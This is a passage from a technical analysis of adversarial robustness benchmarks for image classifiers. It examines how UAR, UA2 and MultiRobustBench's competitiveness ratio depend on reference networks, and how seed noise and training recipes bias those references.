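Here each attack has its own single strength, whereas UAR used six. Four of the core attacks (JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor) share their names with attacks in the 2019 suite. The others overlay wood grain or coloured polygons, shift the colours in horizontal bars, or make the picture look blocky. The benchmark has low, medium and high versions, and the reported results use the medium one. Defenders may not train on any of the test attacks.

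UA2 has no denominator, and the rewrite doesn't mention ATA or UAR. It gives no reason for dropping them.

The finding about ℓ2 training also held under the new score, UA2. Among ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, UA2 was 1.6% without a defence, 10.0% after training on ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 and 13.9% after training on ℓ2 changes of length 5. These figures can't be compared directly with an mUAR of 50.7, because mUAR is a share of what specialists reach, while UA2 is a share of all pictures.

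A badly trained reference network cannot introduce errors into UA2, but UA2 brings back the problem that ATA was meant to solve. Two of the best models in the rewrite have similar averages but very different profiles. They are DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled images without adversarial training, and a vision transformer (ViT-base) trained on ℓ∞ changes of 4/255.

| Model | JPEG | Kaleidoscope (coloured polygons) | Snow | UA2 over all eight |
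|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 14.3% | 46.2% | 14.2% | 27.7% |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞-trained | 52.6% | 8.1% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

DINOv2 is ahead by 1.9 points. If a network trained on the JPEG attack could reach 55% and one trained on Kaleidoscope could reach 90%, the ViT would be close to the limit on JPEG, and both models would be far from it on Kaleidoscope. If the limits were instead 90% on JPEG and 55% on Kaleidoscope, DINOv2 would be close to the limit on Kaleidoscope. The 2019 values for attacks with the same names can't supply these limits, because the rewrite measures strength on different scales. Snow's strength, for example, ran from 0.0625 to 8 in 2019, and its medium strength is now 15.

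## The competitiveness ratio: one small network per attack

In July 2023, Dai and colleagues presented a benchmark in which every score depends on reference models, three months before Kang and colleagues published their rewrite without them. Dai and colleagues tested 16 defences on CIFAR-10 against nine types of attack: ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, StAdv and elastic warps, ReColor colour shifts, two JPEG attacks, and changes limited by LPIPS distance. Each type comes in 20 strengths, which makes 180 attacks per defence and 2,880 evaluations in all.

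The attack strengths rise in equal steps, whereas Kang and colleagues had used ATA to match strengths across attacks. For ℓ2, the steps are 0.125 wide and end at 2.5. Defences trained on ℓ2 changes normally use a limit of 0.5, which is the fourth step. The usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) falls between the sixth and seventh steps. Most of the tested strengths are therefore greater than those used to train these defences.

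### A game against the best model

Dai and colleagues derive their score from a game between a learner and an attacker:

1. The environment fixes a set K of attacks that can occur at test time, and a tolerance γ.
2. The learner, who may know only some of the attacks in K, trains a model h using that knowledge.
3. The learner wins if the error of h over K is at most γ times the lowest error over K that any model in H could have. Otherwise the attacker wins.

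The highest error at which a model still wins depends on the error of the best model in H. With γ = 1.1, a model with an error of 70% wins if the best model in H has an error of 65%, but loses if the best has an error of 50%.

A learner's knowledge set is the set of attacks it may use. Tramèr and Boneh, and Maini, Wong and Kolter, worked with full knowledge, where the learner trains on all the test attacks. Partial knowledge, where the learner knows only some of them, is closer to real deployment, because people keep inventing new attacks. None of the 16 defences had trained on all the test attacks, so the benchmark measures performance under partial knowledge or none. The only defence with no knowledge is Jin and Rinard's manifold regularization, which trains with random noise instead of attacks.

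Step 3 needs a definition of error over a whole set of attacks. The learner could average the errors or take the largest. Dai and colleagues mainly keep the errors separate and compare each with the optimum for that attack.

### From the game to a score

The game compares errors, but the competitiveness ratio (CR) compares accuracies. For a single attack P, the CR is 100 × acc(h, P) / acc*(P). The two measures can differ widely. Under a hard attack, a defence that scores 5% where 25% is possible has an error only 1.27 times the optimum (95% against 75%), but its CR is 20 because it has lost four fifths of the achievable accuracy. Under an easy attack, a defence that scores 90% where 99% is possible makes ten times as many errors as necessary, but its CR is still 91.

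There are two leaderboards, one for the average over attacks and one for the worst attack:

CR_avg(h; K) = 100 × average over P in K of [ acc(h, P) / acc*(P) ]

CR_worst(h; K) = 100 × minimum over P in K of [ acc(h, P) / acc*(P) ]

Unchanged pictures count as one more attack, of strength zero, so K has 181 members, all weighted equally in the average. If K contains only the strengths of one attack type, Dai and colleagues call the result single-CR.

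UAR adds up accuracies over the attack strengths and then divides, while CR_avg divides at each strength and then averages. The invented elastic defence from the previous section, with accuracies from 80% down to 2%, had a UAR of 64.1. With the same six ATA values as denominators, its average ratio is 54.8 and its worst is 8.9. The average ratio is lower than the UAR because the defence does badly at the severe strengths, where ATA is low, and UAR gives those strengths little weight.

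Dai and colleagues object to mUAR because it weights all attack types equally and so can still be biased by differences in difficulty. This objection is weak because CR_avg also weights every type equally, since each has 20 strengths, and mUAR divides by a reference for every type before it averages. The two scores really differ only within a type.

An appendix defines two more variants, which aggregate across attacks before dividing. CR_exp divides the average accuracy by the average of the optima, and with a single attack type it reduces to UAR. CR_max divides the lowest accuracy by the lowest optimum. The two invented defences from the opening section show how much the choice of variant matters. The optima are again 90% under attack A and 25% under attack B.

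| | Accuracy under A and B | CR_avg | CR_worst | CR_exp | CR_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 60%, 20% | 73.3 | 66.7 | 69.6 | 80.0 |
| Defence 2 | 75%, 5% | 51.7 | 20.0 | 69.6 | 20.0 |

CR_exp can't distinguish the two defences, for the same reason that a plain average couldn't. CR_max compares the defence's accuracy on the attack it handles worst with the specialists' accuracy on the attack they handle worst, and these may be different attacks. It can never be lower than CR_worst. On the real leaderboard, both variants gave higher scores. CR_exp kept the top three of the average ranking in the same order, while CR_max reversed the top three of the worst-case ranking.

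All these formulas also use a different baseline from the game. If the learner's error is an average or a maximum over K, the game compares it with the best *single* model for the whole set. The scores use a separate optimum for each attack, and a single model may be unable to match them all. A CR of 100 can therefore be unattainable, for the same reason as a UAR of 100. Separate optima are more practical to estimate because people know how to train a model against one attack, whereas finding the best single model for 181 attacks is an open research problem.

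### Training the reference networks

To estimate acc*(P), Dai and colleagues train three ResNet-18 networks per attack, each for 100 passes through the training pictures in batches of 256. The learning rate, which scales each adjustment of the parameters, is 0.1 for the first 50 passes, 0.01 for the next 25 and 0.001 for the last 25. They keep the version of each network with the highest robust accuracy on the test set and use the mean of the three accuracies as acc*(P). They also train three networks in the ordinary way to provide the reference for unchanged pictures. They chose ResNet-18 for speed, and add that this choice lets the score reflect gains from better architectures.

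The training attack usually takes 20 steps of size ε/18. Under an ℓ∞ limit, these steps can move a pixel value by a total of 1.11ε, enough to get from the original value to the edge of the permitted range but not from one edge to the other. The ℓ1, elastic and JPEG attacks use the settings from the papers that introduced them.

Some reference networks train on a different attack from the one the benchmark runs. The benchmark tests the three ℓp types with two of the four AutoAttack components to save time, since it runs 60 ℓp attacks per model. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks train on plain PGD, and the ℓ1 networks train on a version of PGD with an adaptive step size. The LPIPS networks train on a fast approximation, while the LPIPS test runs two attacks for 40 steps each and counts a failure if either succeeds. The other five types use the same attack procedure for training and testing.

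To avoid a separate run on every picture at each of 20 strengths, Dai and colleagues use a binary search to find the smallest strength at which the model misclassifies a picture, which takes about five runs. They then assume that the model classifies the picture correctly at every lower strength and misclassifies it at every higher one. This holds for an exact attack because its perturbation sets only grow with ε. A real attack can miss a mistake, and one miss can make a picture look safe at several strengths.

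Dai and colleagues never say whether "per attack" means one set of networks for each of the nine attack types or one for each of the 180 combinations of type and strength. Counting the three networks with ordinary training, the first reading gives 30 networks and the second gives 543. The second seems more likely, but the question remains open. They define every strength as a separate attack and describe the references as trained directly on the attack of interest. They also give a training strength for every other network they train but none for the references, and a single network per type would need one. But the benchmark's graphs compare each defence with adversarial training on "that perturbation type", which favours the first reading. Their slides mention training on "each individual attack", which fits either.

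If Dai and colleagues trained only one set of networks per attack type, acc* would be too low at most strengths, and every defence's CR would be too high there. Even if they trained one set per strength, they test each reference only at the strength it was trained on, whereas ATA searches over training strengths.

### What the leaderboards showed

The top three entries on each leaderboard in the paper were:

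| Defence | Clean accuracy | Score | Share of the 181 attacks seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Average CR* | | | |
| Madaan, Shin and Hwang, three ℓp attacks plus extra data | 88.87% | 67.76 | 8.84% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, ℓ2 plus a million synthetic images | 91.79% | 65.44 | 2.76% |
| Madaan, Shin and Hwang, three ℓp attacks | 81.45% | 63.54 | 8.84% |
| *Worst-case CR* | | | |
| Variation regularization, LPIPS | 72.47% | 3.30 | 11.60% |
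| Perceptual adversarial training, LPIPS | 71.58% | 3.04 | 11.60% |
| Manifold regularization | 72.14% | 2.47 | 0.55% |

A score of 67.76 means that, averaged over the 181 conditions, the model reaches about two thirds of the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained for the same condition. It is not the percentage of attacked pictures that the model classifies correctly. The score is respectable for a defence trained on fewer than one in ten of the conditions, but the average may combine near-perfect ratios at mild strengths with very low ones elsewhere.

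Even the best entry on the worst-case leaderboard has only 3.30% of the reference accuracy under its worst attack. If the reference reached 60% there, the defence classified about 2% of the pictures correctly. Its accuracy can't have been above 3.3% even if the reference was perfect, and random guessing gets 10%. A classifier that gives every picture the same label would have a worst-case CR of at least 10, about three times the best entry's score.

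This comparison is relevant in practice because real networks start out guessing. Dai and colleagues tracked a network as it trained on ℓ∞ changes. At first it was essentially guessing, which gives about 10% accuracy even under the worst attack. Its worst-case CR then fell quickly over the first 50 passes and stayed low, while its average CR generally rose. The network had learned features that made it more accurate under most of the attacks, but one of the remaining attacks could exploit those same features.

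The defences are weakest against warps. The highest single-CR for elastic attacks was 38.48, meaning that the best available defence kept about 38% of a specialist's accuracy. It was a network Rebuffi and colleagues had trained on ℓ∞ changes. The highest single-CR for StAdv was 50.35, from perceptual adversarial training. Neither defence was among the top three on average CR.

An attack can have a low CR even when specialist networks resist it easily, as long as other kinds of training do not help against it, so these figures do not show that warps are the hardest attacks in absolute terms. None of the 16 defences had trained on either kind of warp, which suggests that robustness to changes in pixel values carries over poorly to changes in pixel positions. However, training on an attack evidently isn't always enough when a network has to learn to resist another at the same time. Dai and colleagues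 added elastic warps of strength 0.7 to the training of an LPIPS network whose elastic score had been falling as training went on, and the training curves barely changed.

Clean accuracy is a poor predictor of a defence's average CR. The three leaders on worst-case CR had the lowest clean accuracies of any defence, yet they ranked fourth to sixth on average CR. Surprisingly, one of them is manifold regularization, which never trained on an attack. But a lead of 3.30 over 2.47 is little reason to prefer one defence over another when all of them do worse than guessing.

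### The stability constant

The reference networks have a second job in the benchmark. A defence trained on ℓ2 changes of up to 0.50 should not collapse at 0.51, and Dai and colleagues wanted a number for how smoothly accuracy declines as attacks get harder. They measure an attack's difficulty s(P) by the error of the ResNet-18 trained on it. The stability constant is then

SC(h) = max of |acc(h, P₁) − acc(h, P₂)| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|,

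where P₁ is an attack that the defence trained on (or no attack), P₂ is any other attack in K, and the two differ in difficulty by at most 3 percentage points. Suppose the reference error is 40% under P₁ and 42% under P₂, and the defence's accuracy drops from 55% to 45%. This pair gives a ratio of 10/2 = 5, and the pair with the largest ratio sets the constant. Lower is better.

The published constants are far above 5, ranging from 457.71 to 1,110 among the ℓ2-trained defences and reaching 5,823 for perceptual adversarial training. Such values are possible only if the denominator is tiny. A 58-point difference in accuracy gives about 5,800 if the two reference errors differ by 0.01 points, which is one image in a test set of 10,000. A different seed could easily change a reference error by more than that. The constant's exact size therefore means little, because it depends heavily on which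 two attacks have almost the same reference error.

Comparisons between defences trained on the same attack are safer because they use the same pairs of attacks, and the MultiRobustBench site also advises comparing defences this way. In such comparisons, variation regularization, which pulls a network's outputs for different versions of a picture closer together, lowered the constant from 2,309.5 to 1,801 for ℓ∞ training and from 5,823 to 4,947 for LPIPS training. Manifold regularization has a constant of only 1.75, but it trained on no attacks, so its P₁ can only be the unchanged pictures, and few attacks are within 3 points of those in difficulty. When Dai and colleagues narrowed the limit to 1 point, its constant fell to 0.

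### Later use

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used average CR to test a new method for training on many attacks. Generating every attack at every step is slow, so the method picks one per step. It more often picks attacks where training has recently lowered the loss, both under the attack itself and under the others, but still occasionally tries neglected ones. In the main experiments, with 21 attacks, this took about 2,400 seconds, compared with 47,000 for a method that uses all the attacks at every step.

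They compared the method with one entry from the MultiRobustBench leaderboard on each of four architectures:

| Architecture | Leaderboard entry | Its average CR | Average CR of the new method | Training compute, entry and new method (10¹⁵ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Manifold regularization | 58.74 | 61.87 | 39.0, 28.3 |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | E-AT | 52.17 | 51.89 | 6.0, 6.2 |
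| WRN-28-10 | Madaan, Shin and Hwang | 63.54 | 61.05 | 621.0, 52.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Perceptual adversarial training | 58.49 | 57.17 | 457.0, 94.8 |

The new method wins on one architecture and loses on three, by margins between 0.28 and 2.49. Wang and colleagues call these results competitive or superior. The better argument for the method is that it uses about a twelfth of the competitor's compute on WRN-28-10 and a fifth on ResNet-50. The comparison behind its one win is also not quite equal. The 21 attacks of the main experiments include elastic, JPEG, perceptual and all three ℓp attacks, so if the benchmark runs used the same set, the method had been trained on most of the attack types in the test, while manifold regularization had been trained on none. CR does not adjust for this, which is why the leaderboard lists the share of attacks seen in a separate column.

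Wang and colleagues report plain accuracies for their main results and use less computation to account for attack difficulty. They adjust the strength of the attacks outside the ℓp family until an existing ℓ∞-trained network scores between 20% and 60% under most of them. This avoids extreme strengths without training any specialists. However, it measures how hard an attack is for that network, and an attack that leaves it with 20% accuracy might be nearly impossible for any model to resist or easy for one trained on it.

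The worst-case result has been used more widely than the method, but not always reported accurately. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use it to argue that defenders should plan to update models quickly after new attacks appear, since no model is likely to withstand them all. They give the best defence's robustness under the worst attack as 3.3%. But 3.30 is a percentage of the reference accuracy, so the defence's own accuracy must have been below 3.3% unless the reference accuracy was 100%. The error doesn't weaken their argument, because the correct figure is even worse, but reading the average CR of 67.76 as an accuracy would make a defence look far more robust than it is.

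Members of the group later built such an updating method, but they did not score it with CR. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) report accuracy under each attack, the average, and the share of pictures classified correctly under every attack. They trained a WRN-28-10 on ℓ2 changes, then fine-tuned it as StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor attacks arrived in turn. With a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's outputs, the final model averaged 58.85% over the four attacks and classified 34.92% of the pictures correctly under all four. Fine-tuning on the most damaging known attack for each picture gave 57.71% and 36.02%, so which method is better depends on the measure used.

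Their own results include rough references for interpreting these figures. The final model scored 68.14% under ℓ2 attacks and 36.39% under ℓ∞ attacks. Networks that they trained on only one of these attacks, without the penalty, reached about 70% and 51% respectively. The final model had about 97% of the single-attack network's accuracy under ℓ2 but only about 71% under ℓ∞, so further work would be more useful on ℓ∞. The single-attack networks have the same architecture as the final model, unlike the ResNet-18s of MultiRobustBench.

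*Auto-ART* (2026) likewise cites the gap between average and worst-case robustness but measures it in raw accuracy. Across ten RobustBench models, average accuracy over several norms was 12.3 points below accuracy under ℓ∞ alone, and accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 points below. Models trained against ℓ∞ were consistently weakest under ℓ1. Without a model trained against ℓ1 for comparison, we can't tell how much of the 23.5-point gap comes from the defence failing to generalize and how much from the ℓ1 limit being harder to withstand.

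## What dividing by an estimate does to the score

UAR and CR both divide by an accuracy that somebody measured on a trained network, and that accuracy is unlikely to equal the optimum. For one attack P at one strength, the effect of the error is simple. If r is the reference accuracy,

reported score = 100 × acc(h, P) / r = true score × acc*(P) / r.

A reference that is 10% too low makes every score 11% too high. This error multiplies every score by the same factor, so the order of the defences stays the same, and a reader who only wants to compare defences against P can ignore the reference. The reference matters for estimating how much room for improvement is left.

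An error of a given number of points distorts the score more when the attack is hard. If the reference falls 2 points short of the optimum, scores come out 2.6% too high when the optimum is 80% and 25% too high when it is 10%.

For UAR, the cancellation extends to all six strengths of an attack type, because UAR divides every defence's summed accuracy by the same summed ATA. Ranking defences by their UAR against elastic attacks therefore gives the same order as ranking them by their average accuracy over the six elastic strengths. The reference networks affect this ranking only through the choice of strengths, which was partly based on ATA.

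### References as weights

Averaging ratios over several attacks is different. Each point of accuracy under attack P then counts in proportion to 1/acc*(P), so the references act as weights, and a wrong weight can reverse a ranking. Take two invented defences and two attacks:

| | Accuracy under attack 1 | Accuracy under attack 2 | Average CR, references 80% and 20% | Average CR, references 80% and 40% |
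|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 60% | 10% | 62.5 | 50 |
| Defence B | 40% | 16% | 65 | 45 |

The accuracies of A and B are the same in both cases. A is 20 points ahead under attack 1 and 6 points behind under attack 2. If the reference for attack 2 is 20%, a point under attack 2 counts four times as much as a point under attack 1, so B's 6-point lead outweighs A's 20-point lead. If the reference is 40%, a point counts only twice as much, and A scores higher. The two defences tie at a reference of 24%, so an error of just over four points can put the wrong defence first.

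In general, A's lead over B is

CR_avg(A) − CR_avg(B) = 100 × average over P of [ (acc(A, P) − acc(B, P)) / r(P) ].

If every reference is too low by the same proportion, the size of the lead changes but the same defence stays ahead. The order also holds if one defence is at least as accurate as the other under every attack, because no set of positive weights can then put it behind.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) relied on comparisons of roughly this kind in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, before they had a normalised score. They tested 32 attacks of five types on ImageNet-100. At every pair of training strengths they compared, training on ℓ2 changes gave slightly lower accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks than training on ℓ∞ changes did, but higher accuracy against the other four types. Any weighted average over those four types therefore favours ℓ2 training, whatever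 the references are. An average that also includes ℓ∞ attacks could favour ℓ∞ training only if it gave those attacks a very large weight.

### A ratio of sums and a mean of ratios

UAR and average CR can give very different results on the same accuracies. The published ATA values for the ℓ∞-JPEG attack on ImageNet-100 are a good test, because the last one is tiny. The defence in this table is invented:

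| Strength | ATA | Defence's accuracy | Ratio × 100 | Weight of the ratio in UAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 85.0% | 70% | 82.4 | 23.9% |
| 2nd | 83.2% | 60% | 72.1 | 23.4% |
| 3rd | 79.3% | 45% | 56.7 | 22.3% |
| 4th | 72.8% | 20% | 27.5 | 20.4% |
| 5th | 34.8% | 3% | 8.6 | 9.8% |
| 6th | 1.1% | 2.2% | 200.0 | 0.3% |

The ratio of sums is 200.2 / 356.2, which gives a UAR of 56.2. The plain mean of the six ratios is 74.6. If the defence's last accuracy falls from 2.2% to 1.1%, the UAR falls only to 55.9, but the mean of ratios drops almost 17 points, to 57.9. That 1.1-point change in accuracy is about 55 of the 5,000 test pictures.

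The last column explains the difference. A ratio of sums is itself a mean of ratios, with each ratio weighted by its reference:

Σ acc / Σ r = Σ [ r × (acc / r) ] / Σ r.

UAR gives the sixth ratio a weight of 0.3%, compared with one sixth in a plain mean. Kang and colleagues describe their normalisation as stable, and it is stable against errors in the reference. If the best achievable accuracy at the sixth strength were really 2.2%, twice the published ATA, correcting the reference would lower the defence's UAR by 0.2 points and its mean of ratios by 16.7 points.

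UAR is stable because it gives almost no weight to severe attacks. A defence's accuracy could fall to zero at the sixth strength without visibly changing its score. The plain mean gives severe attacks more weight, but at the sixth strength it mostly measures noise. A network that gave every picture the same label would be right 1% of the time there and would get a ratio of 91.

How bad this gets depends on the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, a constant answer is right for 10% of the pictures under any attack, so a reference below 10% must be too low. If nobody uses such a reference, a point of accuracy under the hardest attack counts at most about ten times as much as a point on unchanged pictures. On ImageNet-100, the minimum is 1%. With the published ATA values, a mean of ratios would give a point under the most severe JPEG attack 59 times the weight of a point under the most severe fog,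 where ATA is 64.7%. Average CR has so far been used to rank defences only on CIFAR-10, which limits the problem. A version for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, would need either a limit on the attack strengths or a minimum value for the references.

CR_exp divides a defence's average accuracy by the average of the references. This denominator is the same for every defence, so CR_exp ranks defences exactly as their plain average accuracy would. CR_exp kept the top three of the average leaderboard in the same order, so the reference networks that Dai and colleagues trained, which took a lot of computation, made no difference to the order of those three. These three defences scored higher under CR_exp than under average CR because they keep a larger share of the reference accuracy under easy attacks, to which CR_exp gives more weight.

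### Which attack counts as the worst

Worst-case CR uses only the attack with the lowest ratio, and which attack that is depends partly on the references. Suppose a defence scores 30% under attack X and 12% under attack Y, with references of 90% and 30%. The ratios are 33 and 40, so X is the worst attack even though the defence is more accurate under it. If the reference for X is too low, the defence is further from the optimum than its score indicates, but X is still the right attack to work on. If the reference for Y should have been 40%, the correct ratio for Y is 30, so Y is the worst attack and the benchmark has identified the wrong one.

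Errors in the references roughly cancel in the average CR but not in the worst-case CR. If a defence reaches exactly half the optimum under each of 181 attacks, and the references have independent random errors of about 5%, its average CR will be very close to 50. Its worst-case CR will typically be about 44, because the minimum falls on the attack whose reference is most overestimated. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since neighbouring strengths of one attack type have much in common, and this dependence would make the effect smaller.

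On the actual worst-case leaderboard, dividing by the references does change the order. CR_max uses the same denominator, the lowest reference, for every defence, so it ranks them by lowest raw accuracy. That ranking reverses the leaderboard's top three, putting manifold regularization first and variation regularization third. The same attack therefore cannot have given all three defences both their lowest accuracy and their lowest ratio, because dividing by a single reference cannot change an order.

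It is hard to say which order to trust more. The top two scores, 3.30 and 3.04, differ by about 9%, so if different attacks are worst for the two defences, an error of that size in one reference could swap them. If the same attack is worst for both, both scores are divided by the same reference, and an error in it would not change their order. This second case is plausible because both defences trained on LPIPS changes, and Dai and colleagues found that elastic attacks dominated the worst-case score of LPIPS-trained networks when they added synthetic training images.

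### The objection to mUAR

Making an attack type harder does not bias mUAR if it reduces every network's accuracy by the same factor. For example, if thicker fog halved every network's accuracy, including the reference's, each defence's UAR for fog would not change, and neither would its mUAR.

mUAR weights the attack types unequally in terms of raw accuracy. A point under attack type A counts in proportion to 1 / ΣATA(A). The six ATA values sum to 449.6 for fog and 356.2 for JPEG, so a point under JPEG counts 1.26 times as much as a point under fog. This is the correction for difficulty that Dai and colleagues say is missing. The correction is small because Kang and colleagues had already chosen attack strengths of similar difficulty.

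UAR is still biased between different strengths of one attack type, although Dai and colleagues credit it with removing that bias. Within a type, UAR ranks defences by plain average accuracy, which Dai and colleagues themselves criticise because differences in difficulty distort it. Their objection would have been a good one if they had applied it to strengths instead of types.

Neither score can correct for a lopsided choice of strengths. Consider a defence that keeps 95% of the reference accuracy under mild attacks, where the reference is 85%, and 30% under severe ones, where it is 25%. Now test it on two attack types that differ only in the strengths somebody picked:

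| | UAR | Mean of ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Five mild strengths, one severe | 91 | 84 |
| One mild strength, five severe | 56 | 41 |

A reader would conclude that the defence handles the first type far better, although it behaves identically under both. In their May 2019 paper, Kang and colleagues deliberately produced a similar illusion with raw accuracies. When they restricted their results to biased ranges of ε, ℓ1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than on the full ranges.

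Calibrating attack strengths by ATA, which came three months later, addresses this bias directly but imperfectly, since fog never becomes severe in the published table. MultiRobustBench has no such calibration, so its average CR is probably more exposed to the bias than mUAR is.

### Scores above 100

If a defence scores above 100 under a single attack, the reference was below the best accuracy achievable by any class of models that includes the defence. The excess also gives a minimum size for the error. For example, a score of 120 against a reference of 50% means that the optimum is at least 60%. A score below 100 does not rule out the same error. If the reference is 60% and the optimum is 90%, a defence with 50% accuracy scores 83 when it should score 56.

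An average can hide a ratio above 100, as it did with the 200 in the JPEG example. The UAR scores that Kang and colleagues published in 2019 are all below 100, even for networks trained on the attack being scored. But their tables contain an example of a ratio above 100 on unchanged pictures, which UAR excludes but CR counts as one of its attacks. A ResNet-50 trained normally on the hundred classes of ImageNet-100 classified 86.7% of the pictures correctly. A ResNet-50 trained on all thousand ImageNet classes, then restricted to those hundred, got 94.2%. With the first network as the reference, the second would score 109. The two networks have the same architecture apart from the number of outputs, so 86.7% is at least 7.5 points below what a ResNet-50 can reach on those pictures.

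The 2023 rewrite by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues allows two more comparisons, although they don't compute the ratios. Under ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached 38.9% accuracy and a ConvNeXt-base, a more modern network, reached 58.0%. Both were trained on ℓ∞ changes. With the ResNet-50 as the reference, the ConvNeXt would score 149, which proves that 38.9% is far below the optimum over all architectures. Another ResNet-50 could probably also do better, since this one was trained at twice the strength of the test and was right on only 54.5% of unchanged pictures, but the ConvNeXt's result doesn't prove it.

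The other comparison is a warning. On ImageNet-100, Kaufmann and colleagues attacked DINOv2, which had no adversarial training, and an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 with changes of up to 8/255, using three searches of increasing power:

| Search | DINOv2 (ViT-large) | ResNet-50, ℓ∞-trained at 8/255 | DINOv2's score with the ResNet-50 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 37.7% | 15.7% | 240 |
| PGD with an adaptive step size | 14.5% | 14.7% | 99 |
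| The same, plus a targeted search with a different loss | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0 |

The score of 240 shows that the optimum against that particular PGD search is at least 37.7%. It is not evidence about the optimum against the exact attack, since DINOv2 did well only because PGD struggled to find its adversarial examples. A score above 100 is therefore a reason to run a stronger attack on the defence before concluding that the reference is too weak.

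If the defence survives, the obvious fix is to raise the reference to its accuracy and recalculate every score. Capping ratios at 100 isn't enough. In the JPEG example, a cap would lower the record holder's score from 200 to 100, but a defence with 1.1% accuracy would also keep its score of 100, even though the record holder is twice as accurate. Raising the reference too early is worse, though. If a benchmark had adopted DINOv2's 37.7% as its new reference, the ResNet-50's score under PGD would have fallen from 100 to 42, even though a better search fools DINOv2 on every picture.

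## Seeds, checkpoints and weak attacks: which way the estimate errs

A score above 100 can show that a reference is too low, but most errors in a reference can't be detected this way. The reference accuracy is a statistical estimate of acc*, and for most steps in producing it we can at least work out whether they raise or lower the estimate.

### The mean or the best of several runs

Networks that differ only in their seed start from different random parameters and see the training images in a different order, so their accuracies differ slightly. Dai and colleagues average three such runs per attack. This mean estimates the accuracy of a typical run of their recipe, whereas acc* is a maximum over classifiers. For a fixed test set and attack algorithm, every run gives a lower bound on acc*, and the best run gives the tightest one. But the best run improves with the number of runs, so a laboratory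 with more computers would get a higher reference from the same recipe.

Suppose the accuracies of single runs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

standard error of the mean of n runs = σ / √n, which is 0.58σ for three runs,

expected accuracy of the best of n runs = μ + c·σ,

where c is 0.85 for three runs, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

Several groups have published how much results vary between runs for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Pan and Yao ran PGD training with and without a running average of the parameters, using three seeds for each. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports five runs of standard adversarial training, and *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) reports four runs of the SNAP method.

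| Recipe and test attack | Mean | σ | Standard error, three runs | Expected best of 3 | Expected best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training, AutoAttack | 44.33% | 0.08 | 0.05 | 44.40% | 44.53% |
| PGD training with averaged parameters, AutoAttack | 50.49% | 0.15 | 0.09 | 50.62% | 50.87% |
| Standard adversarial training, 100-step PGD | 52.6% | 0.18 | 0.11 | 52.8% | 53.1% |
| PGD training with SNAP, ℓ2 attack | 66.9% | 0.57 | 0.33 | 67.4% | 68.3% |

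Noise of this size hardly affects a score under a single attack. A standard error of 0.09 on a reference of 50.49% moves a score of 60 by about 0.1. The mean and the best of three are also so close that the choice between them matters little, as long as the benchmark states which one it uses.

The spreads are themselves rough estimates. With only three runs, a measured σ of 0.08 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.04 to 0.5. Noise can also be larger relative to accuracy under severe attacks. For networks trained on two-step PGD, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a σ of 0.65 at a mean accuracy of 42.97% and 0.55 at 18.52%, so σ doubled from 1.5% of the accuracy to 3%. Under attacks that change only a few pixels, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) found spreads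 of 0.2 to 0.7 points. Spreads can be much larger for other measures of robustness. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found a standard deviation of 28.8 points across ten seeds in the robustness that a verifier can prove.

The normal formulas fail when some runs collapse. Pan trained one fast method four times without a safeguard against catastrophic overfitting. Two runs reached about 50.7% under AutoAttack and two ended near 7.5%, so the mean, 29.1%, is more than 20 points from every run. A defence with 45% accuracy would score 155 against that mean and 89 against the best run. With the safeguard, four runs reached 50.19%, 50.40%, 50.61% and 50.60%, and the best was only 0.16 points above the mean.

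Extra seeds can't average out the error from the choice of test pictures either. At an accuracy near 50%, choosing 10,000 test pictures at random gives a standard error of 0.5 points, about three times a typical spread between seeds. The spread between seeds is smaller because they are tested on the same pictures and mostly fail on the same ones. Pan ranked pictures by how well they survived AutoAttack and found an average rank correlation of 0.82 between 16 healthy models. The defence is tested on those pictures too, so some of the error cancels in the ratio.

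The best run may score highest partly because of which images are in the test set. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* cites work by Jordan (2023) in which seeds that did better on one test set did no better, on average, on a second. If this also holds for robust accuracy, the best run's accuracy is a valid lower bound on the best achievable accuracy for the benchmark's images, but it would fall back towards the mean on new ones.

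Noise between runs affects ATA more than it affects a mean of three runs. Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100 against eight attacks, apparently with one run for each attack and strength, and ATA takes the best result across training strengths. If two strengths are equally good, taking the higher of two single runs raises the estimate by about 0.56σ on average, or 0.1 points if σ, the standard deviation between runs, is 0.2. Kang and colleagues found minor deviations when they repeated part of their results with new seeds, which suggests that this noise is small. But the repeat used the same architecture and training recipe, so it could not reveal an error in either.

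### Errors that every run shares

The average squared error of a reference splits into two parts:

average of (reference − acc*)² = (shared error)² + σ² / n.

More runs reduce the noise in the estimate but not the error from using a weaker training recipe. For ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, a reference trained with plain PGD is at least 6.16 points too low, because averaging the parameters raises accuracy by that much. The square of that error is about 38, while the noise term for three runs is 0.002. Another 300 runs would therefore be more useful for trying other recipes.

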